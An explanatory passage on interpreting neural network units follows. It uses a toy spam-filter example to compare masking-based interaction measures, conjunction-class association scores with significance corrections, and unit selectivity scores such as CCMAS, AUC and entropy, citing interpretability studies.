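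Masking can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data. A gray square in a photograph adds edges, and a unit may respond to those edges rather than to the object's absence. Ren and colleagues masked the feature map after an early layer instead of the pixels. This method cannot test units before that layer, and each position in the map already combines several neighboring pixels.

If "free" and "click" always occur together in the training mail, gradient descent changes a unit's weights for the two words by the same amount at every step, so any difference between the weights comes from their random starting values. Masking can correctly show that a unit depends on "free" and not on "click", but a second training run might produce the opposite result. It's worth repeating the test on a network trained from a different start and, where possible, comparing the masked messages with real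 ones that contain only one of the words.

### Limiting the number of masked inputs

Each additional feature doubles the number of masked inputs, from 4 for a pair to 1,024 for ten features and about a million for 20. With ten features, Ren and colleagues needed 35 to 40 seconds per input. Zhang, Ren and Lou divided each image's feature map into 25 blocks. Testing every combination of masked blocks would have required about 34 million runs per image, so to measure interactions they masked only the ten blocks with the highest average activation and left the other 15 in place. For a related measurement that covered the whole map, they merged neighboring blocks into 13 parts, which took 8,192 runs.

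Grouping features hides any conjunction within a group. If "free" and "click" are in the same group, the analyst masks them together, and the AND between them looks like the effect of a single feature.

The features left unmasked can also change the result. In the four-word unit, the interaction between "click" and "prize" is 0 when "free" is absent, but 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.5 when "free" is present. An analyst should therefore report which other features were present, and preferably repeat the test on many messages.

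The number of runs is mainly a problem when searching for unknown conjunctions. Testing a candidate already found from the weights or the activating inputs, such as "free AND click", takes only four runs per message. Interactions between fewer features can also be measured more accurately. The interaction of k features combines 2ᵏ outputs, so if each output has an independent random error of size σ, the error in the interaction is 2^(k/2) × σ, which is 2σ for two features and 32σ for ten.

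### Separating AND from OR

Consider again a deeper unit that outputs 1 if either word is present and 0 if neither is. The masking interaction describes it with three terms: 1 for "free", 1 for "click" and −1 for the pair. A single OR term with a value of 1 would be simpler. Ren and colleagues therefore split the output into two parts, v_and and v_or, which add up to v. They apply the usual formula to the first part and a mirrored version to the second:

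I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v_or(N \ T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here N is the set of all features, and N \ T is what remains after masking T. The output can be split in many ways, and Ren and colleagues choose the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions. For the deeper unit, that gives one OR interaction of 1 and no AND interaction.

For the ReLU unit with a bias of −0.5, this rule doesn't give a unique answer. One description assigns 0.5 to each word and 0.5 to their AND, while another assigns 0.5 to the OR and 1 to the AND. Both reproduce the outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and have a total of 1.5, so the size of the AND interaction can depend on which solution the optimizer finds. Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge that AND and OR terms are only one way to describe what a network computes.

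### Which conjunctions training learns first

Ren and colleagues used masking interactions to test whether classifiers of images, text and 3D shapes learn small conjunctions before large ones, which counting weight signs in Adler and colleagues' networks could not show. At several points in training, they took 50 test inputs per network and masked ten parts of each. They then grouped the large interactions by the number of parts involved, called the order, and added up their sizes within each group. An interaction counted as large if it was at least 3% of the average difference between the class score on a full input and on a fully masked one.

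Before training, medium-order interactions dominated. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrank almost to zero while low-order ones grew. In the second phase, the networks gradually learned interactions of higher and higher order. This phase began at about the time the gap between training and test loss started to widen, a sign of overfitting.

Random outputs would produce roughly the same initial pattern. Ten parts form 210 sets of six but ten sets of one, and the random error is also larger for larger sets. If the outputs were independent random numbers, the total for sets of six would be about 120 times the total for single parts. Medium-sized interactions therefore probably decline in the first phase because the outputs become less random, as Ren and colleagues also argue, and not because the network loses useful conjunctions.

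To make overfitting easier to see, they had given random labels to 1% of the training examples in two image datasets and 5% in a third. This may have increased the number of large interactions late in training, since a network has to memorize wrong labels. But the random labels can't fully explain the two phases, which also appeared on Tiny-ImageNet, where no labels were randomized.

Ren and colleagues explain the second phase with a mathematical model in which noise in the network's parameters falls during training. Noise affects large interactions most, so the model suppresses them until the noise is low enough. The model's curves closely match the measured ones, but the researchers chose the noise level at each point to give the best match and took the target interactions from the fully trained network. They also say it isn't clear how the noise level relates to training time.

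Later experiments support the link between large interactions and overfitting. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two networks on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet and checked which interactions appeared in both. The networks shared more than 70% of the total effect of single parts, but about 33% for sets of six. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that large interactions emerged on only some inputs, and that many had opposite signs and largely canceled. *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (2025) adds an intermediate phase, in which the new interactions generalize less well but the test loss is still falling.

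Many of these studies share authors and methods, so evidence from a different method is useful. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) tested the language model BERT on artificial text that preserved interactions only up to a chosen order. BERT stopped improving on text with only low-order interactions after about 60 epochs (passes through the training data), but continued to improve on text with high-order interactions. It therefore learned in a similar order, although it was predicting masked words instead of classifying.

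### The bottleneck at medium order

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, report that networks have particular difficulty learning interactions of medium order, but they use "order" in a different sense. They measure the interaction of a pair of features while m other features are present, average it over all possible choices of those m features, and call m the order. For "click" and "prize" in the four-word unit, with "free" as the only other word, the interaction is 0 at order 0 and 0.5 at order 1.

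In image classifiers, language models, 3D shape classifiers and networks for tabular data, plots of the strength of these interactions against their order were nearly always U-shaped. Strength was high when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the features were present, and lowest near 50%. The pattern appeared by the tenth epoch and lasted throughout training.

Their explanation is that there are far more ways to choose a medium-sized context than a very small or very large one. With 12 features, a pair has one possible context of size 0, 252 of size 5 and one of size 10. If the gradients from different contexts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel when averaged. Deng and colleagues prove that, if these gradients average to zero, the strength of learning at order m is proportional to

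(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

where n is the number of features and C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts. For 12 features, the strength at order 5 is about 3% of the strength at order 0, and at order 10 it is about 9%. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replaced n with a much smaller number, arguing that networks learn redundant features.

The averaging could also produce some of the U shape even if the network had no difficulty learning medium-order interactions. If a pair's interaction varied at random from one context to another, its average over 252 contexts would usually be much closer to zero than its value in a single context. The average at medium order can therefore be weak even when the interaction is strong in many contexts.

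The result also doesn't imply that networks struggle to learn medium-sized conjunctions. For example, an AND of five features among 12 outputs 1 only when all five are present. The average interaction between two of those features is 0.08 at order 5 and 1 at order 10, because the other three are more likely to be present in a larger context. This conjunction has order five in Ren and colleagues' study, but here it appears mainly as a high-order interaction.

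Deng and colleagues also changed the training loss to encourage or suppress interactions of chosen orders. Networks trained to favor medium-order interactions learned them strongly, so the bottleneck is a tendency of standard training, not a fixed limit. Suppressing high orders raised an AlexNet's training loss from 0.004 to 0.093 but reduced the gap between training and test loss from 0.58 to 0.38. Suppressing low orders increased the gap to 0.76. On a census dataset, suppressing high orders raised a small network's accuracy on inputs altered to fool it from 38% to 42%, while suppressing low orders lowered it to 7%. Because these experiments change the interactions directly, they are stronger evidence that order affects generalization than observing that the two change together during training. But they measure interactions in the class score, so they don't show how any particular hidden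 unit changed.

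## Scoring how strongly a conjunction goes with one class

Masking can show that a network combines "free" and "click", but not whether the combination is a sign of spam, because the pair might be just as common in legitimate mail. To find out, an analyst only needs to count how often the pair occurs in labelled messages of each class. In the mailbox, 100 of the 200 spam messages contain both words, and so do 20 of the 800 legitimate ones.

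### Lift, likelihood ratio and odds ratio

Of the 120 messages with both words, 83% are spam, against a base rate of 20%. Lift is the first figure divided by the second:

lift = P(spam | pair) / P(spam) = 0.833 / 0.2 = 4.2

The likelihood ratio compares how common the pair is in the two classes:

likelihood ratio = P(pair | spam) / P(pair | legitimate) = 0.5 / 0.025 = 20

The odds ratio compares the odds of spam in messages with the pair and in messages without it. The odds are 100 to 20, or 5, with the pair and 100 to 780, or 0.128, without it. The odds ratio is therefore 39, and its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, is 3.7.

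Lift is the easiest score to explain. A lift of 4.2 means that a message with both words is 4.2 times as likely to be spam as an average message. Unlike precision, lift also accounts for how common the class is. In this example, 80% of messages are legitimate overall, compared with 59% of those containing "free". The word's lift for legitimate mail is therefore only 0.74, although its precision alone might make it look like a sign of legitimate mail. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) describes the same problem in a search of a benchmark dataset for frequent rules with high precision. The top 197 million rules all linked features to outcomes that those features made less likely.

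The drawback of lift is that it can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate. If the pair stays equally common within each class and only the share of spam changes, the lift changes a great deal:

| Share of mail that is spam | Share of messages with the pair that are spam | Lift | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 83% | 4.2 | 20 |
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 20 |

The likelihood ratio is therefore better for comparing mailboxes with different amounts of spam, or for test data with equal numbers from each class. Multiplying it by the odds of spam in the whole mailbox also gives the odds of spam for messages with the pair. Here the whole-mailbox odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and the likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds for messages with the pair are 5.

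Data miners call the likelihood ratio the growth rate. A set of features whose growth rate reaches a chosen threshold is called an emerging pattern. *Contrast Pattern Mining* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2022) traces that term to 1999. For one class in one dataset, precision, lift and growth rate rank conjunctions in the same order. *SCR-Apriori for Mining 'Sets of Contrasting Rules'* (2019) makes the related point that every threshold on precision has a matching threshold on growth rate.

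The odds ratio can rank conjunctions differently from the likelihood ratio because it also takes account of the messages without the pair. A conjunction found in 25 spam messages and 4 legitimate ones has a likelihood ratio of 25, higher than the 20 for "free AND click". Its odds ratio is lower, at 28 compared with 39, because it misses most of the spam. The odds ratio is also useful when someone has collected extra messages containing the pair. Doubling the number of "free AND click" messages in both classes lowers the likelihood ratio from 20 to 13.7 but leaves the odds ratio at 39. The log odds ratio is the weight that logistic regression would give the pair if it were the only feature. A value of 0 means the pair has no association with either class, and swapping the classes changes only the sign.

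People often misread an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. "Free" has an odds ratio of 7, although it is only 2.8 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds ratio alone also doesn't show how common the pattern is in either class, as Chen and colleagues note.

An analyst can also replace the true labels with the network's predictions. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) describes this use of emerging patterns. If the filter marks all 120 messages containing the pair as spam, the pair's precision is 100% for predicted spam, compared with 83% for actual spam.

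### Whether the pair adds anything to its words

The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 for "free" and 0.65/0.225 = 2.9 for "click". If the words occurred independently within each class, the ratio for the pair would be the product of these, 8.1. The actual ratio is 20, so the joint occurrence adds a factor of about 2.5.

This is the assumption behind the naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from separate words. Comparing the expected and actual counts shows where it fails:

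| Class | Messages with "free" | Messages with "click" | Expected with both | Actual with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 140 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 91 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 200 of 800 | 180 of 800 | 45 | 20 |

The pair occurs in spam only 1.1 times as often as independence predicts, but in legitimate mail it occurs less than half as often as predicted. Most of the extra factor therefore comes from legitimate messages, which tend to contain one word or the other rather than both.

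The comparison can mislead when features duplicate each other. If "gift" occurred in exactly the same messages as "free", each word and the pair would have a likelihood ratio of 2.8. The product of the two words' ratios would be 7.8, so the pair would seem to carry less evidence than its parts, when the second word actually adds no evidence to the first.

We can also compare how much "click" changes the odds of spam with and without "free". In messages without "free", "click" raises the odds from 30/440 to 30/160, a factor of 2.75. In messages with "free", it raises them from 40/180 to 100/20, a factor of 22.5, which is 8.2 times as large. This ratio is larger than 2.5 because the likelihood ratios for the single words already include the messages that contain both. The logarithm of 8.2 is 2.1, which is the interaction that logistic regression would fit. It has the same form as the masking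 interaction.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Characterizing Discriminative Patterns*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pattern is present reduces uncertainty about the class. They scale it so that 1 means no uncertainty remains. A pattern shows *improvement* if it scores higher than its best subset, and *synergy* if it also scores higher than the sum of its separate parts' scores. In the mailbox, "free" scores 0.14, "click" 0.13 and the pair 0.27. The improvement is 0.13, but the synergy is less than 0.01, far below the paper's threshold of 0.05. Mutual information averages over all 1,000 messages, and each word provides some evidence in about a third of them, while the pair occurs in only 12%. The same pair can therefore have a strong interaction and almost no synergy, so an analyst who reports that a conjunction "adds" something should name the measure.

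Fang and colleagues found that most high-scoring patterns score high because of their parts. In ten standard datasets, about 27,800 patterns had mutual information above 0.1, but only 35 of them improved on their best subset by more than 0.05, and just one had synergy above 0.05. In three genetic datasets, where genes may compensate for one another, 49 of 1,710 patterns improved on their best subset by more than 0.05, and 20 had synergy above 0.05. The thresholds are arbitrary and one dataset supplied most of the 27,800 patterns, but the gap is large enough to justify routinely comparing a pattern with its parts.

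Adding a feature to a conjunction can raise its precision in the sample by chance. Suppose 12 of the 120 messages with "free" and "click" also contain "regards", and 11 of the 12 are spam. Adding "regards" then raises precision from 83% to 92%. Hämäläinen and Webb recommend checking such a gain with Fisher's exact test, restricted to the messages that satisfy the simpler rule. If "regards" had no link with spam among those 120 messages, at least 11 of the 12 would be spam 37% of the time, so there is no reason to add the word. The same test strongly supports adding "click" to "free", with a p-value below 10⁻²⁵.

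The answer can also depend on what the rule is for. In one of Hämäläinen and Webb's examples, 50 of 100 inputs belong to a class. A general rule covers 60 inputs, including all 50 in the class, and a narrower rule covers 30, all in the class. The narrower rule has higher precision, 100% against 83%, and the difference is significant (p = 0.0004). But it misses 20 members of the class, and a test of what the general rule gains by including them gives a much smaller p-value, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. An analyst who wants a reliable sign of the class would keep the narrower rule, while one who wants the best overall description would discard it.

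A third factor can explain the whole association. Suppose one bulk mailer sent all 120 messages that contain the pair, plus 12 that don't, and 10 of those 12 are spam. Then 83% of the mailer's messages are spam whether or not they contain the two words. The pair would still help to find spam in this mailbox, but only because it identifies the sender.

### One class against the rest or against its nearest rival

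With several classes, a conjunction can have a high likelihood ratio without identifying the class. Suppose the 800 legitimate messages are 50 newsletters and 750 personal messages, and 18 newsletters and two personal messages contain both words.

| Comparison | Share of spam with the pair | Share of the other class with the pair | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam against all other mail | 50% | 2.5% | 20 |
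| Spam against newsletters | 50% | 36% | 1.4 |
| Spam against personal mail | 50% | 0.27% | 188 |

The pair separates spam from personal mail very well but hardly separates it from newsletters. The score against the rest doesn't show this because newsletters are a small part of the rest. If half of the 800 legitimate messages were newsletters, and the pair's frequency within each class stayed the same, that score would fall from 20 to 2.8. The score against the nearest rival, the class other than spam where the pair is most common, would still be 1.4.

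Comparing a class with all the others combined suits a detector that has to pick out that class from mail with a known mix. An analyst who claims that a conjunction is characteristic of a class should also report how the class compares with its nearest rival, the other class in which the conjunction is most common. This second score is noisy when classes are small. With 100 classes of 20 images each, for example, a conjunction will be unusually common in some of them by chance. It helps to choose the rival on one part of the data and calculate the ratio on another.

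### Conjunctions with few examples

A conjunction found in two spam messages and no legitimate ones has an infinite likelihood ratio. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call such a conjunction a jumping emerging pattern. But even if its words had nothing to do with spam, there would be about a 4% chance that both messages were spam. A conjunction that occurs in only one message has a lift of 5, the highest possible in this mailbox, if that message is spam.

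The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to each count, but it can give misleading ratios when the classes differ in size. Adding 0.5 to every count in the pair-by-class table gives the two-message conjunction a ratio of (2.5/201)/(0.5/801) = 19.9, slightly above the smoothed ratio of 19.5 for "free AND click". Even a conjunction that never occurs gets a ratio of about 4.

Adding imaginary messages in proportion to the base rate avoids the problem. With one extra spam message and four extra legitimate ones, the odds for the two-message conjunction become 3 to 4. Dividing by the base-rate odds of 0.25 gives a ratio of 3. "Free AND click" gets 16.8, and a conjunction that never occurs gets 1. We can choose how many imaginary messages to add, and adding more pulls the ratios for rare conjunctions closer to 1. The generalization quotient, one of the measures in Chen and colleagues'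 survey, makes a simpler adjustment by dividing the number of examples in the class that contain the conjunction by the number outside the class that do, plus a constant. With a constant of 1, it gives 2 for the rare conjunction and 4.8 for "free AND click".

A confidence interval is useful even for common conjunctions. If a of the n₁ spam messages and b of the n₀ legitimate ones contain the pair, the approximate standard error of the log likelihood ratio is

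√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀)

For "free AND click", this is 0.23, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 13 to 31. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 20 legitimate examples, so collecting more spam would barely narrow the interval.

### Searching through many candidates

A vocabulary of 2,000 words contains 1,999,000 pairs. If none of them were related to spam, up to 100,000 would pass a test at the 5% level. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) warns that larger searches can produce millions of false associations.

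The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024) defines the family-wise error rate as the probability of reporting at least one false discovery. The correction keeps this rate at 5% or less. "Free AND click" passes easily, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. A pair found in ten messages can't pass even if all ten are spam, because its p-value is then 8.5 × 10⁻⁸. Hämäläinen and Webb describe methods that leave such untestable pairs out of the number of tests, which makes the threshold for the remaining pairs less strict.

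Including larger conjunctions makes the correction much stricter, since the same vocabulary has 1.3 billion sets of three words. Testing them together with the pairs would lower the threshold to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Hämäläinen and Webb's tutorial also covers a method that splits the 5% between sizes. If pairs and triples get half each, the threshold for pairs is 1.25 × 10⁻⁸, over 300 times less strict, but the threshold for triples is about twice as strict as the shared one.

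Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when candidates overlap, as "free AND click" and "free AND click AND prize" do. Shuffling the class labels accounts for the overlap. As when checking a unit's formula, the analyst repeats the whole search after each shuffle and records the best score. If none of 999 shuffles produces a best score as high as the original one, the corrected p-value is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001.

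Shuffling all the labels tests only whether a conjunction has some link with the class. Since "free" alone is linked to spam, "free" combined with a common but irrelevant word may also pass this test. To test whether "click" adds anything to "free", the analyst should shuffle labels only among the 340 messages that contain "free". Testing whether "free" adds anything to "click" requires a second shuffle, among the 310 messages that contain "click".

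Testing on held-out data is a less demanding solution. The analyst searches one half of the mailbox, picks perhaps 20 promising conjunctions, and tests only those on the other half, where each needs a p-value below 0.0025. The analyst then reports the likelihood ratio from the second half, because the search tends to pick conjunctions whose scores are too high by chance in the first. However, a rare conjunction may fall almost entirely into one half, and the result can depend on how the analyst splits the data.

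### Consistency of effect inside the network

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, score conjunctions by their effect on the network's output instead of by counts. They measure masking interactions in the log odds of the correct class, on several inputs from the same class. For each set of features S, m⁺ is the number of inputs on which its interaction is large and positive, and m⁻ is the number on which it is large and negative. Their general cutoff for "large" is 5% of the strongest interaction on that input. The discrimination power of S is

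β(S) = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻)

If a set has a large interaction on ten inputs, and the interaction has the same sign on nine of them, β is 0.9, whether that sign is positive or negative. In a classifier of 3D shapes, for example, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score for "motorbike" on all five examples shown, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it.

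Li and Zhang tested networks trained on tabular data, images and 3D shapes. They averaged β over all sets, giving more weight to sets that had large interactions on more inputs, and the average was usually above 0.8. In a network that predicts location from wifi signal strength, average β fell as they randomized more of the training labels and as they mixed more random noise into the training inputs. The score therefore responds to whether the data contain a regular pattern to learn.

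In another experiment, the data contained useful patterns, but the network could classify the pictures without them. Li and Zhang took the task of telling pictures of birds from pieces of background and colored every bird blue and every background red. Three image classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the recolored pictures, up from about 96% on the originals. Interactions among several image parts usually made up only a small share of the total strength of large interactions. The formula for this share counts only sets of more than two parts, so the result doesn't rule out pairs. But it shows that a classifier can be perfectly accurate with few large conjunctions, since color alone was enough to separate the classes.

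Although β is called "discrimination power", it measures only whether a conjunction has a consistent effect within one class, without comparing that class with others. Suppose the mailbox filter's AND unit adds 2 to the log odds of spam whenever both words occur. The interaction is then positive on all 100 spam messages with the pair, so β for spam is 1. If the filter moves to the web shop, where 400 of 800 legitimate messages also contain both words, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 1. But β for spam is still 1, because its calculation never includes a legitimate message.

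Nor can β fall below 0.5, and it is well above that by chance when a set has large interactions on only a few inputs. If the sign of each interaction were a coin flip, the average β would be:

| Inputs with a large interaction | Average β from coin flips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.54 |

Coin flips would give a β of at least 0.8 more than a third of the time with five inputs, and about 1% of the time with 20. Li and Zhang used 20 labelled bird pictures, 50 faces and 100 motorbikes. An average β above 0.8 is therefore good evidence of consistency for sets that recur often, but weak evidence for rare ones.

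Coin flips may also be too low a baseline. An accurate network usually scores the correct class higher on the full input than on the masked one, which requires the positive interactions to outweigh the negative ones. If 80% of all large interactions were positive, a set with signs drawn at random from them would have a β of about 0.8. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest a smaller imbalance. In their image classifiers, canceling positive against negative interactions of the same order left about 25% of the total strength on average, so the stronger sign accounted for about 62% of the total. These were different networks, and the figure weights interactions by strength, so it is only a rough guide to the right baseline for β.

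Later papers on these interactions have mostly examined whether they recur. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions* (2024) repeats the definition of discrimination as a consistently positive or negative effect. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), an interaction generalizes if it is frequent in both the training and the test data. *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* replaces an earlier definition, which also required a consistent effect on one category, with a check of whether a second network trained on the test data has the same interaction. Zhang and colleagues used a check of this kind and found that 42.7% of the total positive effect generalized, but only 31.6% of the negative effect did. β ignores this difference because it treats both signs alike. An interaction can pass any of these tests and still be equally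 common in every class.

Counting messages from both classes would supply the missing contrast. Li and Zhang measure the log odds of the correct class, so an interaction that favors spam counts as positive on spam messages and negative on legitimate ones. Across the whole mailbox, the pair has m⁺ = 100 and m⁻ = 20. The share m⁺/(m⁺ + m⁻), using m⁺ even when m⁻ is larger, is 83%, which is the pair's precision. In the web shop, the share is 20%, the same as the base rate.

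## Scoring how well a unit separates one class from the rest

A hidden unit outputs a number, whereas a conjunction is either present or absent, so there are two ways to score the unit. We can choose a threshold and count the messages whose activations exceed it, or we can compare the unit's activations on spam with its activations on all other mail. The same unit can look very different under the two methods.

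### Seven scores for two units

The mailbox's AND unit, ReLU(free + click − 1.5), outputs 0.5 on 100 of the 200 spam messages and 20 of the 800 legitimate ones, and 0 on the rest. The OR unit, ReLU(free + click − 0.5), outputs 1.5 on the same 120 messages, and 0.5 on another 70 spam messages and 340 legitimate ones. For the first four scores in the table, a unit is active when its activation is above 0.

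| Score | Meaning | AND unit | OR unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of active messages that are spam | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Recall | share of spam that activates the unit | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| False-positive rate | share of legitimate mail that activates the unit | 0.025 | 0.45 |
| Informedness | recall minus false-positive rate | 0.475 | 0.40 |
| AUC | chance that a random spam message activates the unit more than a random legitimate one, ties counting half | 0.74 | 0.80 |
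| CCMAS | difference between the mean activations on spam and on legitimate mail, divided by their sum | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Mutual information | reduction in uncertainty about the class, in bits | 0.19 | 0.21 |

*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) from neuroscience and calculated it for the class that activates a unit most on average. CCMAS runs from 0, when the mean activation is the same for every class, to 1, when only one class activates the unit.

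The AND unit has an excellent CCMAS but a mediocre AUC of 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. The unit stays at 0 for half the spam and nearly all the legitimate mail. If we draw one message of each kind at random, the spam message has the higher activation 49% of the time and the two tie 50% of the time. These ties lower the AUC because each counts as only half.

The missed spam hardly lowers CCMAS because CCMAS depends only on the ratio of the two means. The mean activation is 0.25 on spam and 0.0125 on legitimate mail, a ratio of 20, which gives (20 − 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.90. A unit active on only ten spam messages and two legitimate ones would have the same ratio, and therefore the same CCMAS. Its precision would also be the same, but its recall would be 0.05, its informedness 0.0475 and its AUC 0.52.

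The scores also rank the two units differently. The AND unit has higher precision and CCMAS, while the OR unit has higher AUC and mutual information because it also separates messages with one of the words from messages with neither. The OR unit's informedness is lower because of the choice of threshold. With a threshold of 1, it is 0.475, the same as the AND unit's.

### When the class is rare

Suppose the mailbox grows to 10,000 messages but still contains 200 spam messages, and the words stay as common as before within each class. The AND unit is now active on 100 spam messages and 245 legitimate ones. Its precision drops from 0.83 to 0.29 because the base rate of spam has fallen from 20% to 2%.

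Recall, false-positive rate, informedness, AUC and CCMAS stay the same because they are all calculated from shares or averages within each class. Mutual information falls from 0.19 to 0.03 bits, mainly because the class is less uncertain to begin with. Its entropy is 0.72 bits in the first mailbox and 0.14 bits in the second.

Someone who plans to act whenever the unit is active needs to know its precision at the base rate they expect. Informedness, AUC and the likelihood ratio are better for comparing results from different mixes of spam and legitimate mail, but they also depend on which classes make up "the rest".

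To calculate average precision, the analyst sorts the inputs from highest to lowest activation, calculates the precision among the inputs down to each member of the class, and averages the results. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses this score to rank units in a language model. A unit unrelated to the class has an average precision close to the base rate, so readers need the base rate to interpret the score. The AND unit's average precision is 0.52 in the first mailbox and 0.15 in the second.

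That paper ranks inputs by each unit's value before the nonlinear function. For the AND unit, this value is 0.5 with both words, −0.5 with one and −1.5 with neither, so it ranks the messages as the OR unit does, and its AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.80. But the ReLU turns both negative values into 0, so later layers don't receive the extra information. Scores calculated before the nonlinear function can therefore make a unit look more informative than its output is.

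### Scores for many classes

With several classes, CCMAS and mutual information can rank units in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a unit outputs 1 on every input from some classes and 0 on every input from the rest.

| Classes that activate the unit | CCMAS | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| one | 1.00 | 0.47 bits |
| five | 0.38 | 1.00 bits |
| nine | 0.06 | 0.47 bits |

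The second unit gives the most information, because it always rules out half the classes. The third is as informative as the first, because it identifies one class perfectly by being inactive. Its AUC for that class is 0, so an analyst who looks only for high scores would miss it. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) reports units of both kinds in small networks trained on artificial patterns from ten classes. Usually up to 10% of the hidden units separated one class from the rest with no overlap in activation. Far fewer did so when each class had its own output unit, as in an ordinary classifier.

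Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low CCMAS, a limitation that *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also notes. This limitation affected their comparison of image classifiers trained with and without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using the mean and variance of a batch of inputs. Units in the networks with batch normalization had lower CCMAS but higher mutual information, so the conclusion about how batch normalization affects units depends on which score is used.

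Another type of score measures how evenly a unit's activity is spread over the classes. The analyst finds the share of each class that activates the unit, divides these shares by their total so that they add up to 1, and calculates the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over all classes c

Here p_c is the rescaled share for class c. The entropy is 0 if only one class activates the unit, and highest if all classes activate it equally often. For the AND unit, the shares of 0.50 and 0.025 become 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. Like CCMAS, this score ignores recall, so the unit that was active on only ten spam messages and two legitimate ones has the same entropy as the AND unit.

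Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, applied this score to an audio model that has 36,864 hidden units and was trained on recordings without class labels. They tested it on eight datasets of speech, music and everyday sounds, counting a unit as active when its activation was above 0. To deal with rarely active units, they first removed the 5% that were least active. They then kept the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy, and finally required a high activation probability for a particular class.

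The selected units covered nearly every class in all eight datasets, averaging 102 units per class. A network of the same design trained with labels averaged 55 units per class, and 87% of classes had at least one. For a dataset of speakers grouped by gender and nationality, coverage was only 49%.

Because the entropy cutoff is a percentile, it selects about the same number of units from any network, however selective the units are. The higher count therefore can't come from a larger pool of low-entropy units. In the language dataset, 1% of the units is about 369, but the counts for the six languages add up to roughly 1,195, so each selected unit must have counted as specific to at least three languages on average. Kawamura and colleagues also found that classes often shared units, such as classical music and jazz, or angry and happy speech. "Class-specific" here means that a unit prefers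 some classes to others, which is much weaker than separating one class from the rest.

### Why CCMAS fails with negative activations

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but many newer networks use functions such as GELU, a smooth alternative that can. If the mean activation is 0.3 on spam and −0.1 on legitimate mail, CCMAS is 0.4/0.2 = 2, above its supposed maximum. With means of 0.1 and −0.1, CCMAS is undefined because its denominator is 0. With means of −0.1 and −0.3, it is −0.5, even though spam still activates the unit more.

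Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, avoid the problem by measuring activations only after a ReLU. They also add a very small number to the denominator so that a unit with no activity scores 0. *Feature contamination* (2024), which studies GELU layers, replaces the two means in the denominator with their absolute values. This keeps the score in range, but whenever one mean is positive and the other negative, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the score is almost exactly 1. Means of 0.01 and −0.01 would then look like perfect selectivity, however much the activations overlap.

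CCMAS depends on where zero falls on the activation scale. Adding 1 to every activation of the AND unit lowers its CCMAS from 0.90 to 0.10, although the unit separates the classes just as well as before. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so it stays at 0.74, and it also works when activations are negative.

### The Monarch butterfly units in AlexNet

*Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), the best-known comparison of these scores, calculated several of them on the same units, mainly in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Because AlexNet is old, its units may not be typical of current networks, but the reasons the scores disagree apply to any network.

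One study ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and analyzed 5,210 units in the network's last three hidden layers. A unit's precision score was the share of its 60 most activating images that came from a single class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if this share was above 0.75.

In fc7, the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units analyzed had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 when measured on its top 100 images. Across all the units, CCMAS had a correlation of 0.38 with precision and 0.14 with the highest informedness at any threshold.

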